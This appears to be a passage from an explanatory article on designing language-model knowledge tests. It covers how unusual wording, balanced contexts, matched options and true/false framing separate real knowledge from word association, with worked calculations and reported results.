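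Training models to reason has reduced the problem. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did about equally well on common and rare versions of most tasks, but its accuracy at decoding still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. It also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable. Its accuracy at forming acronyms was nearly perfect whether it used the first or second letter of each word, but using the second letter took far more reasoning. An unusual task can therefore be harder for a model even when its accuracy doesn't fall. Current models are much stronger than o1, so these figures are a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its present size.

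### Shallow knowledge or a difficult sentence

Haller and colleagues take their results as evidence of shallow knowledge. On this view, a model that has really learned where Paris is should represent "Paris is in France" as true in any wording. If it does so only in familiar wordings, it has learned something closer to a set of phrases. The translation results fit this view best, because the French sentences weren't especially surprising to the models. The decline on questions that Llama had already answered correctly also fits it.

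The same failures could also occur because the model knows the fact but can't recall it when the wording is odd. If a typo turns "Paris" into "Pairs", the model has to work out which word the writer meant before it can recall anything about the city. The human judgements in FreqBLiMP show that fluent speakers also stumble over unfamiliar words. The losses in maths and cipher decoding show that unusual text can cause errors even when the prompt contains the necessary information.

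Research on recall supports this second explanation, at least for the strongest models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) estimates that Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have stored 95–98% of the facts in its test but can't recall 26–34% of them directly. When the models could reason first, the share they failed to recall fell to 11–12%. When such a model gives a wrong answer, it is more likely to have failed to recall the fact than to have never stored it.

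The two explanations can be hard to tell apart, because a fact that a model can recall in only one wording is both shallow knowledge by Haller and colleagues' standard and a stored fact that is hard to reach. One way to separate them is to state the fact plainly in the prompt just before the odd version. If the sentence is the problem, the model should still make errors. If it answers correctly, the wording alone can't have been the obstacle.

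Repeating each question in several wordings also helps, because it separates questions that a model always gets wrong from those it gets wrong only sometimes. Romanou and colleagues did this by splitting the variation in a model's results into two parts:

total variation = variation between questions + variation between wordings of the same question

Suppose a model always answers five of ten questions correctly, always gets three wrong, and answers the other two correctly in half of their wordings. Its average score is 60%, so the total variation is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The two unstable questions each contribute 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which averages to 0.05 over all ten. Wording therefore accounts for 0.05 / 0.24, or about 21% of the variation. In the actual tests, the share was over 25% for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 and about half for most of the open models. These shares are upper limits, since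 the researchers ran each version only once and some answers may have changed by chance.

The three questions that the model fails in every wording are the most likely to reflect missing knowledge. If a model answers a question correctly in some wordings, it probably has some access to the fact, although on a multiple-choice test it could also be guessing.

### How much one answer reveals

A small calculation shows when an unusual test item is worth its cost. Imagine that a model either knows the facts in a test or relies on word association, and that both kinds of model do well on ordinary items. The model that knows the facts gets 98% of them right and the one that uses the shortcut gets 95%. The strength of the evidence from a correct answer is the ratio of the two:

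likelihood ratio = p(correct if the model knows) / p(correct if it uses the shortcut)

On an ordinary item, a correct answer favours knowledge by 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03 to 1, so it hardly changes our view of which kind of model we are testing. Suppose that unusual items reduce the knowledgeable model's accuracy to 85% and the word-association model's to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. A correct answer then favours knowledge by 0.85 / 0.50, or 1.7 to 1. The unusual items give better evidence even though the knowledgeable model scores lower on them.

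| Items | Model that knows | Model that uses the shortcut | Correct answer, odds for knowledge | Wrong answer, odds for the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 95% | 1.03 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Unusual, shortcut blocked | 85% | 50% | 1.7 to 1 | 3.3 to 1 |
| Unusual, shortcut still partly works | 85% | 80% | 1.06 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Same words in an odd order | 85% | 95% | 0.89 to 1 | 0.33 to 1 |

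How strongly a correct answer favours knowledge over the shortcut depends on how well the shortcut still works on unusual wording. If it gets 80% of the unusual items right, a correct answer favours knowledge by only 1.06 to 1, almost as little as on an ordinary item. Ten correct answers in a row favour knowledge by about 200 to 1 if the unusual wording blocks the shortcut, but by less than 2 to 1 if the shortcut still scores 80%. These ten-item figures assume that the items are independent, which sentences built from one template are not.

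In this example, odd word order makes the test misleading. A program that ignores word order still scores 95%, while the model that knows the facts loses 13 points because the sentences are hard to read. A correct answer is therefore slight evidence of the shortcut, and a wrong answer is 3-to-1 evidence of knowledge.

Wrong answers on unusual items look informative in the second row only because we assumed that a knowledgeable model still gets 85% of these items right. If the difficult wording lowered its score to 60%, a wrong answer would favour the shortcut explanation by only 0.50 / 0.40, or 1.25 to 1. A designer can estimate a knowledgeable model's score by testing models on the same odd wording with the facts stated in the prompt.

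The score that word association alone would get is easier to find, because the designer can run a word-association program on the items before testing any language model. Kauf, Ivanova and their colleagues did this with their sentences about laptops buying teachers.

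## Balancing word association instead of avoiding it

A test writer can also keep the sentences ordinary and arrange them so that a program relying on word association gains little or nothing. This avoids the errors that typos and rare words cause. But each arrangement removes only some kinds of cue, so a program may still be able to use word association on a balanced test.

### Two contexts for every sentence

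Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), the 2024 test by Ivanova and colleagues, builds each item from two short contexts and two target sentences. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, who turns left in one context and right in the other. One target sentence puts the piano on Ali's right and the other on Ali's left. If Ali turns left, the piano ends up on Ali's right, so each target fits only one context.

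To get the whole item right, a model has to give each target a higher probability after the matching context than after the other one:

p(piano on the right, after a left turn) > p(piano on the right, after a right turn)

p(piano on the left, after a right turn) > p(piano on the left, after a left turn)

Suppose a model gives these probabilities:

| Context | Piano on the right | Piano on the left |
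|---|---|---|
| Ali turns left | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Ali turns right | 0.015 | 0.080 |

This model gives "left" a higher probability in both contexts, perhaps because the phrase is more common. If it had to choose a target after each context, it would choose "left" both times and score 50%, even though its probabilities change with the turn. EWoK instead compares the numbers within each column, and the model passes both comparisons. A preference for "left" raises both numbers in that column, so it doesn't affect the result.

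A model could also find every sentence more probable after one of the contexts. It would then pass one comparison and fail the other, for a score of 50%. We can see both preferences cancel by combining the four numbers into one ratio:

(0.020 × 0.080) / (0.015 × 0.060) = 1.8

Doubling either row or either column does not change the ratio. The ratio is above 1 only if the model tends to match the targets with the right contexts.

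The first version of EWoK has 4,374 items in 11 areas of knowledge, including social interactions, such as helping and hindering, and spatial relations, such as left and right. Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters and collected 12,480 human judgements. People scored about 95% and the best model about 80%. The models did best on social interactions and social properties, and worst on physical and spatial relations. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores don't describe current models.

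Using two contexts cancels a preference for a single sentence, but not an association between a context and a target. For example, an item might have the contexts "It is raining" and "It is sunny", and the targets "Mei opened her umbrella" and "Mei put on her sunglasses". A program with only a table of word pairs would match all four sentences correctly. On the piano item, a program that favours repeated words would match the left turn with the piano on the left and get both comparisons wrong. So word association can help or hurt on an item of this form, depending on the item's words.

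We would expect these differences between areas of knowledge if the models relied partly on association. "Help" and "hinder" probably appear near rather different words, while "left" and "right" appear in much the same texts. But people also write more about how others behave than about where a piano is after someone turns, so the models may have learned less about space.

One way to investigate this is to test the same items with a program that uses only word associations. Ivanova and colleagues included one based on word2vec, a set of static word vectors. They also found that word frequency and sentence length affected the models' results. Balancing stops a common word from favouring one answer throughout the test, but it doesn't make every item equally hard.

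### Options that are equally related

An older approach is to choose a right and a wrong option that are equally related to the rest of the text. The psychologists Glenberg and Robertson did this in 2000 with 18 short stories, including the one about filling a sweater with leaves or water. They were testing whether people understand sentences by using their knowledge of what objects physically allow (their affordances).

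In another story, Erik has waded barefoot in a lake and needs to get dry. In the final sentence, he dries his feet with his shirt, his glasses or his towel. Glenberg and Robertson used latent semantic analysis to measure how closely the opening of each story was related to its final sentence, and how closely the object was related to a key word for its use. On average, objects like the shirt scored the same as objects like the glasses on both measures. The towel works too, but it is more closely related to the story.

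Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, gave these stories to three language models. They measured surprisal, which is −log₂ of a word's probability, so each extra bit halves the probability. They also asked students to rate how sensible the stories were, from 1 to 7, and analysed the ratings from 123 students. The table shows which comparisons showed a statistically reliable difference.

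| Comparison | People | GPT-3 | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workable over unworkable, equally related (shirt over glasses) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Closely related over less related, both workable (towel over shirt) | yes | no | yes | no |

RoBERTa preferred the towel to the shirt but not the shirt to the glasses, as we'd expect from a model that relies on association. GPT-3 showed the opposite pattern, and Jones and colleagues suggest that it may use cues deeper than co-occurrence.

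That conclusion depends on how well latent semantic analysis measures relatedness. GPT-3 may have learned associations that this much older and simpler method misses. For example, ordinary text may connect shirts with drying more often than it connects glasses with drying. GPT-3 could then prefer the shirt because of association, even though the two options had matching relatedness scores. GPT-3 also showed no clear preference for the towel, but with only 18 stories, this is weak evidence that association had no influence.

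GPT-3's surprisal explained 13% of the variation in the human ratings, while knowing whether the object would work explained 34%. Jones and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 accounts for about a third of the effect. It may account for less, because the variation it explains need not all be part of that effect. Knowing whether the object would work improved the predictions almost as much when GPT-3's surprisal was already included (a test statistic of 36.8) as when it wasn't (45.7).

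### What matching hides

A simple formula shows what a test loses when association can neither help nor mislead a model. Suppose a model's preference for the possible option over the impossible one is

preference = k + w × (relatedness of the possible option − relatedness of the impossible option)

where k is the contribution of knowledge and w is how heavily the model relies on association. The model chooses correctly if the result is above 0. When the options are equally related, the bracket is 0 and w disappears from the formula.

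Two models can both have k = 1 even if the first ignores association (w = 0) and the second relies on it heavily (w = 2). On a matched item, both have a preference of 1, so they both choose correctly and their scores are identical. If the impossible option is more closely related by 1 point, the first model still has a preference of 1, but the second has a preference of 1 + 2 × (−1) = −1 and chooses wrongly.

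Michaelov and colleagues raise this objection to Glenberg and Robertson's stories, and their own items about parking tickets and cures show how large the effect can be. Accuracy on the English pairs was 78% when neither word was related, but fell to 32% when only the impossible word was related. A test made up only of pairs in which neither word was related would not have revealed this drop.

A better way to balance a test is across the whole set of items. In half of them, association favours the right answer, and in the other half it favours the wrong one. A program that uses only association then gets every item in the first half right and every item in the second half wrong, for a total of 50%. The designer can also measure how much a model relies on the cue:

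association effect = accuracy when association favours the right answer − accuracy when it favours the wrong answer

For Michaelov and colleagues' pairs of unlikely and impossible events, the difference is 95% − 32% = 63 percentage points, although some of it is due to word frequency. A matched test can't measure this difference because it contains neither kind of item.

### The same statement, introduced as true and as false

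Srey and colleagues leave the statements alone and balance the way they score them. They measure how probable a statement is after an introduction such as "The following statement is factually true:" and again after the same words with "false" in place of "true". For a statement y of L tokens, the score is

E(y) = [log p(y, after the "true" introduction) − log p(y, after the "false" introduction)] / L

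They average this over five pairs of introductions. A positive score means that the statement fits better as an example of a true statement. The numbers in this table are invented:

| Statement | Log probability per token after "true" | After "false" | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deserts are dry | −2.0 | −2.3 | 0.3 |
| Deserts are wet | −3.0 | −2.9 | −0.1 |
| Xerophytes tolerate aridity | −6.0 | −6.2 | 0.2 |

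Ranked by probability alone, the true statement about xerophytes comes last, well below the false one about wet deserts. But its rare words lower both of its log probabilities by about the same amount, so subtracting one from the other cancels the effect, and E ranks the two true statements first.

The subtraction works only to the extent that the two errors are the same. If the model's log probability has error e₁ after the "true" introduction and e₀ after the "false" one, the difference between the two log probabilities has error e₁ − e₀, so anything that affects both errors equally cancels.

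Srey and colleagues use this to limit how badly calibrated the method can be. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the statements that it rates 70% likely to be true are true. They turn E into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−(E + a)), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718… and a is the log odds that a statement is true before the model has seen it. If the two errors have the same average, the same standard deviation σ and a correlation of ρ, and if a is right, then

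calibration error ≤ σ / (2√2) × √(1 − ρ)

With σ = 1, the limit is about 0.35 when the errors are unrelated and 0.11 when their correlation is 0.9. Srey and colleagues think a high correlation is plausible because the same model scores the same words twice, but they treat this as something to test.

The results support the basic idea. Across all the models and languages, the log probability had an AUC of 0.63 after the "true" introduction and 0.60 after the "false" one, while the difference between the two log probabilities had an AUC of 0.69. Dividing by length barely changed the results, and using one pair of introductions instead of five lowered the AUC only to 0.67.

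The comparison with asking the model directly is less favourable. The direct method weighs the probability of the answer "True" against that of "False". Averaged over eight languages and 12 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the two methods are practically tied. The average conceals large differences between ways of using the models:

| How the model was used | Asking directly (AUC) | Comparing introductions (AUC) |
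|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Average | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Asking directly worked better whenever the models received plain text, and did badly only in the chat format, which marks the text as messages between a user and an assistant. This may be because chat models often start their replies with other words, which would make the next-word probabilities of "True" and "False" less informative. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so much larger ones may behave differently.

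Comparing introductions gave better calibrated scores than asking directly, with an average error of 0.115 instead of 0.206. Its error was lowest in Hindi and Thai, at about 0.06, but its AUC in those languages was only about 0.6. When half the statements are true, a program that rates every statement 50% likely to be true is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish true statements from false ones. The method also needs the share of true statements to be well calibrated. When Srey and colleagues varied that share without giving the method the new value, the error rose from about 0.1 to as much as 0.4.

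The models' poor results in Hindi seem to come at least partly from difficulty using facts in Hindi, rather than from lacking them. Srey and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to give Hindi statements the same E as their English translations, without telling it which statements were true. On Hindi statements it hadn't been trained on, its AUC rose from 0.57 to about 0.70, compared with 0.88 in English.

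It is less clear whether word association cancels as word frequency does. If "desert" makes "dry" more probable by the same factor after both introductions, the association has no effect on E. A model that relied on association and ignored the introductions would then score every statement 0 and have an AUC of 0.5. Ranking statements by their probability would instead reward the same model for using the shortcut.

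But a model could also have learned that false statements tend to contain words that don't belong together. It would then make "dry" less probable after the "false" introduction, and "Deserts are dry" would get a positive score without any knowledge of deserts. This is similar to the program that looks up whether Paris and France are associated and reverses its answer when the sentence contains "not". Srey and colleagues used short statements about topics such as cities, animals and companies, where the true statements often contain the more closely associated words, so we can't tell from their AUCs how much of the signal is knowledge.

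### Choosing between balanced and unusual sentences

These designs differ in how natural their sentences are, how much work they take to write and which facts they can cover. Each also leaves some cue that a model could use instead of knowledge.

| Design | Naturalness | Work for the writer | Facts it suits | Cue that can remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual sentences | Often low | Finding odd statements that are true | Rarely discussed facts | Oddness as a sign of falsehood |
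| Two contexts and two targets | High, if a little stiff | Four matching sentences per item, or one template for many items | Facts that depend on a situation | Association between context and target |
| Equally related options | Ordinary words, often odd events | Measuring relatedness and collecting human ratings | What objects and people can do | Associations that the measure misses |
| "True" and "false" introductions | Same as the statements | None beyond the statements | Any statement | Mismatched words as a sign of falsehood |

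The main limitation of EWoK's design is the range of facts it can test. Ali can turn either way, but no ordinary context makes it true that Paris is in Japan. Pairing Paris and Tokyo once each with France and Japan would cancel a preference for France, since each country would appear in one true statement and one false one. It would not remove the association between each city and its own country, so a table of word pairs would still get all four statements right.

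With a permanent fact like this one, the association exists largely because the fact is true and people write about it. A writer can look for exceptions, such as the capital of Australia, where association favours the wrong answer, Sydney. But these exceptions are limited in number, and people often get them wrong too, so a test made up of them would measure resistance to common mistakes more than general knowledge. Reversible comparisons between things that people rarely compare, such as the lighthouse and the violin, are easier to produce, and they are balanced as well as unusual.

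Glenberg and Robertson also combined the two approaches in their stories. They matched the options for relatedness and chose uses that readers were unlikely to have come across, such as pressing a skirt with a warm thermos. If a story had used an iron, a model could have succeeded by remembering a common description. Matching alone doesn't rule that out, and neither does a strange event whose words happen to be associated.

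The effort of writing test items matters most when a test has to be replaced. Once a test is public, its answers can end up in the training text of later models, as probably happened with Levesque's crocodile question. EWoK's templates let a designer quickly produce new items by changing the people, objects and places. Handwritten stories take much longer to replace, because the writer has to check relatedness again and find new readers to rate them. But new items from the same template still test the same reasoning. A model that has learned from old items that a left turn puts things on the right can use that rule to solve the new ones.
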